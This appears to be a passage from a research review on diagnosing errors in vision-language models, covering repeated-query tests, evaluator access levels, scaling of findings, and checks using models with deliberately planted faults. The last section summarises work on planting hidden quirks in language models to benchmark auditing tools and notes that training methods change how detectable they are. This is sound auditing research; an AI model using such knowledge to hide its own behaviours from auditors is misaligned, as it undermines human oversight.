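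A tester without internal access can flag likely errors by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. Mann and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers correlated with correctness at 0.43, the strongest of their behavioural measures. The model's confidence may also help if the interface returns probabilities. They found that a hidden-state probe predicted correctness better than confidence did in only three of six comparisons on two sets of everyday visual questions. These results come from models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

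Without probabilities, small effects take many queries to find. The uncertainty in an estimated answer rate p after n runs is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If blurring the lamp lowers the rate of "red" answers from 90% to 85%, the tester needs about 350 runs of both the original and the blurred picture before the difference is twice its standard error.

### What access outside evaluators would need

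Each kind of access makes further methods possible.

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Answers | Blank-image tests, minimal pairs, supplied steps, covering parts of the picture |
| Answer probabilities | Effects too small to change the printed answer |
| Reading hidden states and attention | Probes, logit lens, attention maps |
| Gradients | Gradient-based attribution, attribution patching |
| Changing hidden states during a run | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
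| Training a copy | Whether tuning the language model alone removes the errors |

Evaluators also need a fixed model version and the picture as the encoder receives it, after any resizing. For probes, they need the encoder's output and the connector's output separately.

Evaluators could do all of this without receiving the weights if the developer ran their code on its own machines and returned the scores. The evaluators should keep their test pictures secret until the run, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

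### From small open models to the largest ones

Some internal findings hold in larger models. *Process then Retrieve* repeated its patching test on the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma2 and got much the same result as on the 3-billion-parameter version. The line-and-dots study found that a 32-billion-parameter model contained accurate information internally even when it answered wrongly.

By the measure Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used, Qwen2-VL favoured the picture's colour over the usual one in 75% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 96% at 72 billion. LLaVA-1.5 scored 91% at both 7 and 13 billion. The share of errors can therefore change a lot with size in one model family and not at all in another.

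They also report that copying only the image tokens changed as many answers as copying every token in all three larger models, but not in the small Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. They attribute this difference to scale, but it may come from the choice of layer. In both families they patched the larger model at an earlier layer relative to its depth, where less of the colour information would have moved into the text tokens. Patching all model sizes at several matching relative depths would test this.

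The methods and their controls should carry over to the largest models, and it is reasonable to test those models for the same faults. The rates, layers and attention heads may not carry over. For example, GPT-5 answered every scatter-plot question correctly, while small open models failed many of them. Billa argues that the limit on using non-text information depends on training rather than the number of parameters, but leaves a test at 70 billion parameters to future work.

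### Tests with planted faults

The most direct way to check a diagnostic method is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the method finds it. No published study appears to have done this for the main faults of VLMs, so nobody knows how often a full diagnosis of a VLM identifies the wrong fault.

The closest experiments had other aims. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) damaged chosen layers in the language model of LLaVA-1.6-13B and compared its errors with those of stroke patients. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged text models and found that the pattern of symptoms in their output indicated whether the damage was in attention or in the feed-forward parts. This finding is encouraging for behavioural diagnosis, although the scores for some symptoms depended on who or what did the scoring.

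*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a shortcut in an image classifier by adding a small patch to training pictures of dogs. Its attribution method located the patch better when more of the training pictures contained it. A method that finds a strong planted fault may therefore miss a weak one. The test used only five pictures for each frequency of the patch.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in text models more often. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, uses such models to compare auditing tools. The results need caution, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about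 equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily the logit lens, steering and two other tools revealed the quirk. Quirks blended into the model's original training data were often harder to find than those added afterwards. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviours may not transfer to those that arise naturally.

Researchers could test these methods on VLMs by planting faults in known locations. To create a representation failure for colour, they could use reds and greens of equal brightness and convert every picture to grey before it reaches the encoder. To create a prior override, they could fine-tune only the language model to answer with each object's usual colour. The encoder and connector would be unchanged, so if the original model had named the colours correctly, the visual tokens would still contain the colour information.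 A tester who doesn't know which fault is present would then run the full procedure, and the researchers would count how often each method led to the correct diagnosis.

Such a test would need several versions of each fault, some weak and some strong, made with different training methods. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), the altered model should also show the planted behaviour reliably and otherwise stay about as capable as the original. A VLM that had lost its general ability to describe pictures would be easy to recognise as damaged, so diagnosing it would be a poor test of methods meant for ordinary errors.
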